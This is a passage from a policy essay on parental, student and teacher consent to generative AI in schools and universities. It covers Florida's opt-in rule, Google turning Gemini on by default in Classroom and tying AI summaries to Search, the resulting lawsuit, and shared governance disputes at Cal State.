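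These orders concerned laptops and office software, but their reasoning applies directly to chatbots, because a company that trains a model on pupils' conversations is using those conversations to develop new products. Jones withheld consent for her own children and nothing changed, whereas the Danish father's complaint led to better terms for pupils in 53 municipalities, including those whose parents had never thought about the issue. But the complaint also led to a sudden ban that the pupils of Helsingør had no say in, and it took about four years to reach the general order.

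The EU's AI Act adds duties for particular uses of AI in education that apply whether or not parents consent. It classes a system as high-risk if it decides on admissions, evaluates learning, assigns pupils to a level of education or watches for cheating in tests. Schools using such systems must provide human oversight and tell the people affected, and public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on systems that infer pupils' emotions, apart from medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025.

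Mina's use of the chatbot for history homework would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because the chatbot explains things to her and does not assess her. It would be high-risk if the school used the chatbot's assessment of her answers to decide what she learned next.

### Florida requires a yes

In September 2026 Florida took the opposite approach to Europe and centred its rule on parental permission. The State Board of Education voted on 16 September, and the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* contains the text put before the Board. By 1 July 2027, every school district and charter school board must adopt a policy that meets the rule.

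The rule covers software that uses generative AI and that a school makes available to pupils for instruction, practice, feedback or assignments. When a district approves such a tool, it must tell parents the tool's name, the grades and subjects that will use it, and whether it gives automated feedback. If pupils will use the tool directly, their parents must be able to opt them in. The notice must also describe an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". The definition excludes tools that only staff use and systems that analyse existing data without interacting with pupils. It would also exclude Mina's own account on her phone, unless her school had provided the account.

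Some requirements apply regardless of parental consent. Districts must publish a list of approved tools and give extra scrutiny to those for fifth grade and below. They may not deploy AI that simulates friendship or is meant to meet pupils' emotional needs, and approved tools may not use pupils' data to train commercial models. Education commissioner Henry Mack said parents "need to be at the table", according to WFTV's *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (2026).

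Of the conditions of consent, the rule is strongest on freedom, because a child whose parent refuses is given something else to do. It is fairly specific about purpose, since each notice names one tool and the subjects it will be used in. It does less to keep parents informed. The notice need not mention what data the company collects, although Florida has separate notice rules for online services. Suppliers must disclose any independent studies to the district, but the notice to parents need not include them, and a district may approve a tool that has none. The rule also does not specify how a parent can withdraw permission later in the school year.

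The rule also does little for adolescents. It requires only the parent's consent, whether the pupil is seven or seventeen. Tools must keep records of pupils' conversations for at least 30 days so that parents can read them. This is a useful check when small children use a chatbot, but an older pupil might reasonably hesitate to ask about a novel with a gay narrator if a parent could read the question.

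Critics have focused on the work involved. Andrew Spar, president of the Florida Education Association, a teachers' union, supports guidelines that protect children but wants no extra work for teachers without extra support, according to Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (2026). Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor on the task force that helped create the guidelines, expects them to be "tricky" to implement. She told WFTV that AI personalises work in a way that paper does not, so an exact substitute often doesn't exist. Schools cannot offer a "comparable" alternative to a tool that is much better than anything else. Where an alternative is just as good, parents may wonder why the school bought the tool.

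Sarasota County's schools expect to record permissions for AI tools in the same system that holds other parental permissions, according to FOX 13's *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines*. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) raises the harder question of what a teacher does when an AI tool is part of an assignment for the whole class.

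Florida adopted opt-in in a way that is a little awkward for a policy about giving people a say. Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI law failed in the legislature earlier in the year. One version of its clause on schools, published by the Florida Senate (2026), let parents opt out and required the school to provide another activity without penalty. An amendment of 25 February, also in the Florida Senate papers, changed this to opt-in. Israel said the task force had the same debate. After the bill failed, the state board, whose members the governor appoints, adopted opt-in by a rule that was not expected to need the legislature's approval, though the education department held an online workshop first. An earlier draft had a January deadline and let parents limit how long their child used a tool. Both provisions had gone by September, but it is not clear who asked for those changes.

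Other states mostly prefer opt-out. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets a parent withdraw a child in writing at any time. It covers tools "designed for use by students", and a district might argue that this excludes a general chatbot. It also requires staff to review AI output before anyone uses it in teaching or feedback. Taken literally, that would rule out any chatbot that answers a pupil directly, leaving parents nothing to opt out of, but schools will probably read it more loosely.

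| Measure | If the parent does not reply | What the school must tell families | What protects a family that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's rule, by 1 July 2027 | The child does not use the tool | Name, grades, subjects and type of interaction, for each tool | A comparable alternative without AI |
| Oklahoma's law, since 1 July 2026 | The child uses the tool | Every tool, supplier and purpose, and the data collected and shared, at least yearly | No academic penalty; access to core lessons |
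| South Carolina's bill H.B. 5253 | The child does not use the tool | Tools and data practices, yearly | Parents could sue for damages or a court order |

The South Carolina entry comes from FutureEd's description of the bill as of June. Of the two measures already in force or adopted, Oklahoma's disclosure is more informative and Florida's default is more protective, so a parent might want both.

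Some school districts allow opt-outs that their written policies don't mention. A spokesperson for Orange County's schools in Florida told WFTV that the district's AI policy, which predates the state rule, does not mention opting out, but that parents can ask the teacher to excuse their child from a lesson. Parents who don't know about this option can't use it, and each teacher presumably decides how to handle a request.

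### What one refusal does to a class

If 95% of families agree to a tool and each decides independently, the chance that every family in a class of 25 agrees is 0.95^25, or about 28%. About 72% of classes would then have at least one pupil who may not use the tool and needs something else to do. In a school with 40 such classes, 50 refusals among 1,000 pupils would mean that about 29 teachers have to prepare a second lesson plan.

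Even a very high rate of parental consent often leaves classes without unanimous agreement. In a school with classes of 25, about 97.3% of parents would have to consent for half the classes to be unanimous. If 95% consented, a secondary teacher with five different classes of that size would have unanimous consent in all five about once in 600 cases.

Families do not decide entirely independently, because parents talk to one another and a refusal in one family may lead to several more among friends. Such clustering reduces the number of classes affected. If the 50 refusing pupils all sat in the same two classes, the other 38 classes would need no second plan. Schools can't arrange that without sorting children by their parents' views on AI, which would be a bad basis for assigning classes.

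If 80% of parents sign a consent form, 5% refuse and 15% do not reply, the result depends on how the school treats silence. Under opt-in, silence counts as refusal, so a class of 25 has a 0.4% chance that every pupil can use the tool, and on average five pupils go without it. Under opt-out, silence counts as consent, so the chance rises to 28% and the average falls to one or two. Most teachers would still have to plan for pupils without the tool.

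Teachers have also objected to opt-outs for this reason. Vermont's teachers' union argued against a bill that would let parents take their children off technology at school, saying it would be "burdensome" to prepare every assignment in digital and paper versions (Klein, 2026, *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate*). In Kansas, school districts, the state's teachers' union and even its parent-teacher association opposed a bill to let parents opt out of programmes that give each pupil a device.

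The likelihood that some parents will refuse is a good objection to lessons that cannot work without an AI tool, but a much weaker objection to asking for consent. A teacher who sets a question about 1914 and lets pupils answer it from a chatbot, a book or their notes needs only one lesson plan, however many parents refuse. Planning the alternative first also lets the lesson continue if the chatbot stops working. A few courses do need the tool, such as one on how chatbots behave, and a school could make these optional and tell pupils beforehand what they involve.

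Under an opt-out system, a parent who doesn't reply may have agreed, forgotten, or never seen the letter, and the school cannot tell which. Silence is therefore not consent in the sense used here, and an opt-out is better described as a right to refuse. That right is probably enough for a tool that collects little and that pupils use occasionally. The case for opt-in is much stronger when a tool stores a child's writing or the school requires its use. However, under opt-in, children whose parents work late or don't read the letter's language may miss out even if their parents have no objection, so a school that chooses it should telephone the families who don't answer.

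Indigenous peoples claim a right to consent as a community. The community gives one answer, so a class is not divided between those who consent and those who refuse.

### Students who are adults

University students can consent for themselves. In the United States, FERPA rights pass from parents to the student at 18 or on entering a college or university, whichever comes first. FERPA's exception for school officials also applies to universities, so they can give student records to a qualifying supplier without the student's consent.

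A university might argue that students have already consented to the use of generative AI in teaching, because they chose to enrol and accepted regulations that let academics decide how to teach. Nobody expects a lecturer to ask permission to set an essay or a laboratory report. On this view, a chatbot is another piece of equipment, and a student who dislikes it can study somewhere else.

The argument that students consent by enrolling works for ordinary academic requirements, but for most AI tools enrolment fails nearly every condition of consent except competence. A student who enrolled in 2024 could not have known which chatbot her department would require in 2026. The regulations she accepted were general, and agreeing to be taught is not the same as agreeing to let a company keep her drafts. Withdrawing consent would mean leaving the university. By her third year, with two years of fees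 paid and credits that may not transfer, she is hardly free to refuse. Enrolment is better understood as accepting the university's authority to make reasonable academic decisions. An academic can rely on that authority to require an AI exercise, but must defend the exercise as reasonable and cannot answer complaints by saying that the students agreed to it.

Optional tools raise fewer problems. When California State University provided ChatGPT Edu to its students, they could leave their accounts unused, at least until a course required them. In a required course, smaller concerns such as cost also matter. The Maryland student, for example, objected to paying for a class subscription.

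A university can come much closer to real consent by telling students how a course uses AI before they register. In late summer 2026, Florida's Board of Governors, which runs the 12 state universities, was preparing to require every syllabus to disclose how the academic uses AI and how students may use it, Florida Phoenix reported. This could be nearly enough for an elective, because a student who knows the course requires a chatbot, and takes it when she could have taken another, has made a specific and informed choice. Students can't avoid a compulsory course, so disclosure there has to come with an alternative way of doing the work.

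The proposed framework for the state's 28 colleges, which teach some students who are still at school, is looser. The Florida State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions* (2026), put to the same September meeting as the schools rule, asks each college's trustees to write a policy for students, staff and guests. Each policy would cover assignments, grading and academic integrity, according to CBS News. The draft allows colleges to tell the parents of students under 18 whether a course involves AI, but has no opt-in like the one for schools. A 16-year-old taking a college class in Florida could need a parent's permission to use a chatbot at school but not at college.

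For students of any age, the timing of a notice matters as much as its wording. If students first learn about an AI tool from a syllabus issued in the first week of term, after the deadline for changing courses, they can no longer switch to a course that doesn't use it.

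## AI features added to software already in use

When a supplier adds generative AI to a product that a school already uses, it normally notifies an IT administrator, and students and parents may find out only when they open the program. Under the clause on new features that one Alder Park mother spotted in the contract, the board could approve a spelling checker in June and find in November that it also writes essays, without having voted on the change.

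When a supplier adds an AI feature to software a school already uses, the supplier in effect decides whether it is switched on, because its default setting applies until someone changes it. The supplier has no authority over the school, but many people never change a default, often because they don't know it exists. A feature that is switched on by default can therefore reach thousands of children without anyone at their schools deciding that it should.

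### Six days in August

Teachers use Google Classroom to set and collect work. On 4 August 2026, Google (2026) told administrators that a tab for its chatbot, Gemini, would open to Classroom students from 10 August and be "On by default for teachers and students of all ages". Students could use it to turn their teacher's materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, or to get help with an assignment. Google included the change in a list of product updates, near a quicker way of making marking rubrics. Administrators had six days to react, during the holidays or the busy start of term.

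The change did not affect districts that had already turned Gemini in Classroom off. Elsewhere, students got the tab only if administrators had given them the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from documents. Before August, the default had been "on" only for students aged 18 or over. According to the SmarterArticles blog essay *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026), districts had given permission for 18-year-olds and found that it now covered 11-year-olds. That is probably too strong, since those districts must already have given the 11-year-olds one of Google's AI tools. But a district that lets pupils open a chatbot on a separate page has not decided to put one beside their homework, with the teacher's instructions already loaded.

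Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that Google did not ask schools first, and that several administrators told the *New York Times* they learned of the change afterwards. Torney assesses AI products for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which in January had rated Gemini's school version "High Risk", partly because students could easily leave its guided mode and have it write a whole essay. Some teachers used the chatbot anyway. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes a social studies class in Plymouth, Ohio, that was learning to write prompts by 28 August.

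Defaults can also protect children. In 2021 Google introduced a restricted version of its products for under-18s and applied it to every primary and secondary school whose administrators made no choice, so their pupils had fewer features. In August 2026, by contrast, pupils whose administrators did nothing may have ended up with a chatbot.

### Who can turn a feature off

| Who | Gemini in Classroom | AI summaries in Google Search | What they are told |
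|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sets the default and can change it | Decides whether they appear | Knows of the change first |
| District administrator | Can turn it off for everyone or for under-18s | Has no switch; can add another company's filter | Product notices from Google |
| Teacher | Can set rules for a lesson | Can set rules for a lesson | Whatever the district passes on |
| Family | Can ask the district | Can ask the district | Whatever the school passes on |

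Google states on its policy site that Gemini for Education lets teachers and administrators turn AI on and off within classrooms, but the August notice covers only what administrators can do. To exclude younger pupils, an administrator must put them in a separate group and turn the tab off for that group.

Some switches also do less than their names suggest. Torney reports that Google is rolling out a setting that uses saved activity and location data to personalise results, and that it includes school accounts for under-18s unless someone opts out. An administrator can turn off the recommendations for those pupils, but SmarterArticles notes that this doesn't stop the history setting or delete activity already saved.

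Keeping track of these updates takes a lot of work. Outwood's *Digital updates* (2026), a monthly bulletin from an English group of schools, told staff in July that students could attach work made with Gemini to their assignments and that calendar events could have custom colours. A district without someone to write such a bulletin has to rely on an administrator to notice the important change in the list of updates.

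Whether a school asks parents about a Google product can depend on how Google classifies it. According to Google's guide to AI in education, administrators can enable services outside its core set with parental consent. Government Technology reports that Gemini is a core product, so the consent requirement doesn't apply to it. A school may therefore need parental consent for an online map but not for a chatbot.

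### Search with AI or no search

On 3 November Google reversed the August default. Phillips (2026), its vice president for education, announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom would be off for school students until administrators turned them on. The change gave critics much of what they wanted. James O'Hagan, who runs digital and library services for a Wisconsin district, had said in August that the default should be to require permission.

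Phillips's list also included Google Search, which comes with AI-generated summaries called AI Overviews. According to Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*, the change takes effect in early 2027. Later on 3 November, Google clarified that a school could have Search without Gemini, but not without the summaries. Sequeira (2026), in *Parents across 8 states sue Google over AI in schools*, slightly overstates the choice by describing it as accepting Gemini or risking the loss of Search.

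The clarification may matter less over time, because Google is also putting a tutor into Search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, quotes Google's example of a student who pastes in a physics problem and gets prompts that lead her through it. A pilot was due to begin in selected American schools in November.

McNeal (2026) reports in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that if a school rejects AI, its students will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable. A student who reads the message would reasonably blame the school.

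Critics saw the change as tying, or supplying one product only to customers who also take another. American competition law can forbid this when the seller has market power over the product that customers want. Senator Ed Markey wrote that schools would have to accept potentially harmful technology or lose a critical research tool. Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that Google was using its dominance in search to get ahead of companies with rival AI tutors, as ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports.

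Tying requires two products, and Google has said that it cannot take AI out of Search. This may be literally true, since machine learning also helps to rank the results, but Google already offers Search without the AI summaries. According to its help page, school users under 18 get AI Overviews in "some countries and territories", so pupils elsewhere search without them. Google could have a good commercial reason not to offer that version to American schools, but it would be hard to argue that it can't.

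Rubin reports that some education non-profits were less critical. They thought Google, a dominant company, had finally given districts a way to turn the features off but had explained it badly. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells web filters to schools, was surprised by the anger, since schools had been adapting such products for decades. The critical and the more favourable views are fairly compatible, because the new default for Gemini is a real gain for schools and attaching the summaries to Search is a fair grievance. Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that there are alternatives to Google Search, though a district would have to check their AI features, privacy practices and fit with its other systems.

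### Filters in Chicago, a rally in Seattle

Some districts were already hiding the summaries before November. Fairfax County in Virginia built a browser plug-in to do this. Niles, a small district in Michigan, published a free plug-in with instructions for other schools, warning them that Google often changes its search page and that the plug-in may then need fixing.

Los Angeles told students in September not to interact with the summaries, and in November it disabled them on school devices. ABC News described the change as quiet, and it was reportedly made with another company's app, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the board's AI committee, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. Rubin cites a report that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search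 engines.

In Chicago, board member Karen Zaccor asked for an update at a committee meeting on 3 December. Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, replied that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block the AI search summaries across the district. He had also begun talking to other search companies. According to *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026), nobody announced a moratorium. As in Los Angeles, administrators made the decision, but Chicago's board heard about it in public before the filter reached every school. Students who found the summaries useful had no say, though they lose little because the ordinary search results remain.

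At the same meeting, a mother said she had learned only from her young children that they had watched television or done a Khan Academy lesson at school. A filter does not address the lack of notice to parents, but the superintendent promised to work with the unions on telling parents about screen time.

On 4 November, the day after Google's announcement, a large crowd rallied outside Seattle's school district headquarters to demand limits on classroom technology and a moratorium on generative AI. The superintendent, Ben Shuldiner, announced new limits that day, including less screen time in elementary schools and bans on YouTube, Minecraft and Google's AI tools, but he refused the moratorium. MagicSchool, another company's AI program, stayed in many classrooms because Shuldiner thinks students need to use AI, as long as each tool suits their age.

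This account comes from *SPS Digs In As Community Demands Tech Policy Change* (Cruickshank, 2026), and Cruickshank's newsletter leans towards the campaigners. But Evan Briggs, a member of the district's board, also criticised the administrators, calling their presentation "based on vibes" because it offered no data to justify their use of AI. The campaigners influenced the limits, or at least their timing, but had no share in the decision. One mother at the rally said the district would not let her child opt out of doing schoolwork on a device.

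Seattle's ban on Google's AI tools also leaves the district with a decision to make in early 2027. It can turn on Google Search and accept the AI summaries, filter them as Chicago plans to, or do without Google Search.

### The class action

On 1 December 2026 parents from eight US states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want the court to order Google to disable the AI features in its education products, and they are not seeking damages, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the four legal organisations behind the case.

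The parents allege that Google knowingly marketed defective products to schools, put too many entry points to AI in them, and used a monopoly in education to coerce schools into accepting AI. The press release cites the change to Search as an example of this coercion but contains little about notice. The clearest complaint about notice comes from a Berkeley plaintiff, who says in KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* that teachers had to play "Whack-a-Mole" whenever Google turned on new AI features.

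Google's own notices document the August default, the six days' warning and the terms for Search. The parents say Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops, are in about 80% of American classrooms, and Google says 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, although that case concerned phones and web browsers, not schools.

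The claims of defective products, Google's knowledge of the defects, coercion, and harm to "an entire generation of children" remain allegations. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the AI in Google's search completed all 180 homework assignments in its test. This shows how easily a pupil could avoid the work, but the test did not measure how many do or how much less they learn.

Google replied that it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms, including control over access. This is accurate for Gemini, which a district can turn off, but not for the summaries, which cannot be turned off. The reply also addresses only schools' control, although the plaintiffs are parents.

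If the plaintiffs win, the order they seek would bind families who never heard of the case, because members of a class action that seeks only a court order normally cannot opt out in American federal courts. Utah's state board, which chose Gemini for its schools, and the Plymouth students who were using it for a lesson would both lose it. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law argues that parents deserve a say in their child's education. An order that kept the features off until a school and a parent agreed would fit that argument better than one that removed them for everyone.

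### Does approving a product approve its later features?

A supplier could defend an added feature with four premises:

1. A school that approves software knows that software changes.
2. The terms the school accepted let the supplier make changes.
3. The new feature serves the purpose for which the school approved the product.
4. The school can turn the feature off and has not done so.

If these hold, the supplier concludes, the school has approved the feature.

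Schools know that their software will change, and they depend on updates. Nobody wants a board to vote on a security fix. But schools may not know in advance what the other changes will be. Similarly, a patient who agrees to treatment expects her doctor to adjust the dose, but would still object to an operation she had not discussed.

A contract can make a change lawful, but that doesn't mean anyone at the school judged it to be a good idea, particularly where the school clicked to accept standard terms it had no chance to negotiate. At Alder Park, apparently only one mother had noticed the clause.

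The argument depends mostly on purpose. "Helping students learn" covers nearly anything, so the purpose has to be narrower to mean much. A workable test is whether the feature changes something the school checked when it approved the product, such as the data the supplier collects, the ages of the users, or who writes the text that a child reads. A faster way to hand in work changes none of these. A chatbot in the same program changes at least who writes the text, because the school approved a place for teachers' materials and the program now generates its own. Google can fairly answer that the flashcards draw on what the teacher supplied, which makes the feature more useful, but nobody reads them before the child does.

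Failure to turn a feature off, like a parent's silence, is weak evidence of approval, because the administrator may have been on holiday. Her inaction is stronger evidence after six months' notice than after six days', when it is almost worthless. Administrators cannot turn off the summaries in Search, so leaving them on is not evidence of approval.

Approval covers repairs and modest improvements, but not a feature that would have changed the original assessment. This also limits a supplier's claim to have families' consent. In an earlier privacy suit, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent because it had the schools', according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). Google has also said that it requires schools to get parental consent "when needed", Government Technology reports. Even where American law lets a school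 consent on parents' behalf, the school has not consented to a feature it never considered.

The argument also applies to removals. Schools approved Google Search, but a district that overlooks the notices will lose it in early 2027, in the middle of the school year.

### Contract terms

Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, told Rubin that the important decisions come earlier, in product design and in the contract, and that Google's concessions were "very late in the game". A school can use its bargaining power before it signs to settle what happens when the product changes.

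| Term | What it would prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New generative features start off for students | Children meeting a chatbot that no one at the school chose | Useful features sit idle; more settings for staff to manage |
| Notice in term time, in plain language, with the data involved | Changes that arrive in August | More notices to read; suppliers must hold back finished features |
| Renewed approval for a major change | A vote on one product that ends up covering another | Longer agendas and slower decisions |
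| The right to decline a feature and keep the rest, or leave without penalty | A choice between AI and a basic service | Higher prices; some suppliers will refuse |

A clause for Alder Park might bar the supplier from giving students any feature that generates text, images or sound until the superintendent approves it in writing. The supplier would give 60 days' notice, not counting holidays. If the feature changed the data collected, the ages served or the kind of material students receive, the board would have to vote again. Urgent security fixes would be exempt.

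The requirement for a new vote needs to be defined narrowly. If a district uses 200 products and each gains two features a year, a board voting on all 400 would have about 33 to consider at each monthly meeting, and members would soon approve them in batches without reading. If one feature in ten met the test, the board would vote on 40 a year, or three or four a meeting. Even that is a lot for unpaid members, so some districts might reasonably give the job to a committee of staff and parents that reports to the board.

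Small districts have little power to obtain any of these terms, particularly for free software, where the supplier can decline. Google has changed its terms when customers pressed it together, as the Danish municipalities did. Google's *New updates to ensure safer learning at school and at home* also describes new contractual privacy commitments for education customers who wanted more control over their data. A promise in a blog post gives schools less security than a contract. Google changed the default for Gemini in Classroom in August, announced 85 days later that it would reverse the change, and could change the default again in the same way.

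LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a guide from a regional technology centre for schools, explains that students in New York State have been unable to use Google's add-on services since March 2025 because the services do not comply with the state's student privacy law. Students lost access to YouTube, Google Translate and Google Earth, which their teachers may still show to the whole class.

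## The say of academics and teachers

When Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom, teachers could set rules for its use in their lessons, but only administrators could turn it off. University academics are often in the same position with software their institution licenses, although they have more established ways of taking part in decisions than schoolteachers, parents or students.

Under shared governance, academics, and sometimes staff and students, take part in a university's decisions alongside administrators, usually through an elected senate and committees that approve courses and degrees. Academic freedom is the freedom of academics to teach, research and speak in their field without interference or punishment from their institution. Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer over a contract that binds both. American universities normally divide decisions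 among these three as follows.

| Decision | Who normally has the say | Example with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a degree requires | Curriculum committees and the senate, under shared governance | Every student must take a course that covers AI |
| How one course is taught | The academic, under academic freedom | A lecturer forbids chatbots in her seminar |
| What changes working conditions | Union and employer, under collective bargaining | A contract bars the university from replacing lecturers with software |
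| What the university buys | Administrators | A licence gives every student a chatbot |

Academics' powers have limits even in the first three rows. Trustees can usually overrule a senate, and a lecturer cannot ignore the syllabus her department has agreed. Schoolteachers have less power. Most have no senate and must teach the curriculum their district or state sets, so they rely largely on their union. Some states, including Texas and North Carolina, bar school districts from bargaining with teachers' unions.

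### A purchase that no committee has to approve

University administrators can buy a chatbot licence for all students without a vote by anyone who teaches. The licence creates no course, so no curriculum committee has to vote on it. No academic is required to use the chatbot, so academic freedom is intact. The university can also argue that nobody's pay, hours or duties have changed, so there is nothing to bargain over. But once students have accounts, an academic who sets take-home essays has to decide whether students may use the chatbot, explain the rule and perhaps redesign the assignment.

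The case for giving academics a say in that purchase rests on the premises that academics should have the main responsibility for how students are taught and that giving every student a chatbot changes how they learn. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association that also acts as a union on some campuses, relies on both in its report *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*. The AAUP's 1966 statement on university government gives academics primary responsibility for the curriculum and "procedures of student instruction". The report argues that this responsibility now extends to AI and other educational technology.

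Universities can reply that they buy email systems, laptops and library databases without a senate vote, though these affect teaching too. A senate that had to approve all software would have little time for anything else. The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a library database, can write a student's essay. A better argument against requiring a vote is that most students could use a free chatbot before their university bought one, so a licence may change teaching less than its critics fear. But an administrator who argues this then has to justify the cost mainly by the paid version's privacy and extra features.

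### What 500 members reported

In December 2024, the AAUP surveyed 5,000 randomly selected active members, and about 500, from nearly 200 campuses, replied. Of these, 90% said their institution had introduced initiatives on AI in teaching, research or other work, and 71% said administrators overwhelmingly led the decisions. Some described universities subscribing to AI writing tools for students without involving academics or students. Only 15% said they had to use AI themselves.

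Random selection protects a survey from bias only if most of the people selected reply, and here nine in ten did not. The 71% is about 355 people, or 7% of those invited. The replies alone would allow a true share among the 5,000 of anywhere from 7%, if all the members who did not reply disagreed with them, to 97%, if they all agreed. The true share surely lies well inside that range, but the survey cannot show where. Members with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and people who join an association that defends academics' role in decisions may be quicker than their colleagues to notice when they have no such role. The AAUP committee that ran the survey acknowledges that its respondents may not represent the whole membership, let alone all American academics.

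The 90% figure is the more reliable of the two main ones because it concerns whether a university has started an AI initiative, which critics and enthusiasts should report alike. The other concerns who leads the initiative, and answers to that depend partly on how closely the respondent has followed it. Some of the report's other figures are harder to use. For example, it gives the share who thought AI had worsened enthusiasm for the job as both 76% and 38%, perhaps because only the higher figure includes people who chose "somewhat worse". Although the sample was self-selected, the accounts of several hundred academics who describe the same exclusion are good evidence that it happens and of what it looks like.

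The committee recommends that academics, staff and students each elect members to a body that oversees educational technology. This body would assess tools before the university buys them, have a budget for its own evaluations, and be able to make the university end a contract for a tool it found harmful or unhelpful. The power to end contracts would place the body at partnership or higher on Arnstein's ladder, above placation, where most advisory committees sit. The committee also wants individuals to be able to opt out of a tool without harming their work or studies, and wants universities to get academics' consent before using their lectures as AI training data. Because the body could also impose restrictions from above by cancelling contracts, students who depend on a tool would need a hearing before it voted.

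### Fifty flagship universities

American universities' published rules show the same division of powers. In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) studied the flagship (leading public) university in each of the 50 states. He searched their websites in January 2025, updated the search that August, and coded roughly 400 documents and web pages, including integrity codes, lists of approved tools and sample syllabus wording.

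All 50 universities LaFrance examined leave the rules on students' use of AI to the individual course, and 44 give academics sample wording for their syllabuses. Central offices keep control of data and tools. At 46 universities they publish guidance on these, with 39 recommending approved tools and seven requiring them in certain contexts. The universities differ in tone, with ten promoting AI and eight stressing compliance, but LaFrance concludes that nearly all have settled on the same structure, which reinforces the authority that academics and administrators already had.

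Academics still set the rules on AI in their own classes but have gained no say over purchasing. They also have more work, because each has to write, explain and enforce a rule, usually with a warning from the university not to rely on AI detection software alone. Universities also tell students to ask before using AI, though some of the Maryland workshop students had avoided asking.

LaFrance worked alone, using ChatGPT to suggest other interpretations of the patterns he found. He studied only what universities publish, and a senate may have debated a list of approved tools for months before the university published it. His study therefore shows where the rules place authority, but much less about who influenced them. It also excludes private universities and two-year colleges.

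### ChatGPT for half a million people

California State University (Cal State) has 22 campuses, about 470,000 students and 63,000 academics and other staff. A committee of students, academics and staff advises it on generative AI. *Can Universities Adopt AI Without Turning Students Into Experiments?* (Toczauer, 2026) reports that in 2024 the committee recommended giving everyone access to the tools and training, preferably through products with commercial data protection. On 5 February 2025 the chancellor, Mildred García, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Cal State would pay $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu.

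Cal State awarded its OpenAI contract without competitive bidding, NPR reports in *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, says that it evaluated several companies first and that only OpenAI's price made it possible to reach everyone. NPR also obtained planning documents, including one from December 2024 that described the partnership as a huge opportunity for branding and another that included advice for officials on how to explain the lack of bids. Large institutions routinely prepare for awkward questions, and neither document suggests that the price was bad, but competing bids would have let outsiders check it.

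The committee's advice supported access to AI tools but left open the supplier, the price and the length of the contract. Academics' elected representatives appear to have dealt with those only afterwards. When the systemwide Academic Senate met in May 2025, members questioned the spending, and García told them that the licence was an 18-month pilot, according to Cal State LA (2025). The senate's resolution that month, published by ASCSU (2025), praised her "notable initiative". It also asked Cal State to display the senate's advice above the information about ChatGPT on a web page for academics, a modest request for a body that is supposed to share in governing the university.

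Pressure grew over the next few months. In September, several senators urged García to involve academics more in the rollout, according to Cal Poly Pomona, one of the campuses. In October, CSU Chico's Academic Senate passed a call for shared governance over AI in teaching, which is listed in its *Resolutions & Endorsements*.

The California Faculty Association, which represents around 29,000 academics, librarians, counsellors and coaches, took its dispute over Cal State's AI initiative to the state's labour board. In *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*, the union complains that Cal State gave it no notice of the launch and then refused to negotiate. Cal State's labour officials did not believe the initiative affected terms of employment. The union filed its charge on 13 March 2025, and the hearing began in June 2026, according to *CFA's PERB Hearing on Management's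 AI Initiative Now Underway*. By then the first contract was about to expire and Cal State had signed the next one.

Cal State's position on the chatbot itself is reasonable. Its *CSU AI FAQ* states that academics' use of AI is voluntary and that they keep full authority over their classrooms. Students were also using chatbots anyway. In a Cal State survey in autumn 2025, 84% said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one. The licence probably added little to most academics' workload. The union has a better case about possible later uses of AI, such as software that uses academics' stored course materials or takes over part of their work.

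CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* describes how the chief AI officer at Cal State's Sacramento campus, Alexander Sidorkin, invited academics to send him their course materials in return for a customised tutoring bot. About 18 did so on the first day, before his superiors told him to retract the offer. The faculty union filed a complaint about the offer and about his proposed advice that students could turn to AI when no counsellor was available. In a March 2026 settlement, Cal State agreed to meet the union before introducing any bot whose main purpose is to do union members' work or evaluate academics.

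Unlike the systemwide licence, the Sacramento settlement gives the union a right to be heard before a decision. But it covers only one campus and one kind of tool, and the university can still go ahead after the talks. Sidorkin, a union member himself, thought the complaint made the union look like Luddites. Dozens of his colleagues had built chatbots for their own courses.

### The renewal

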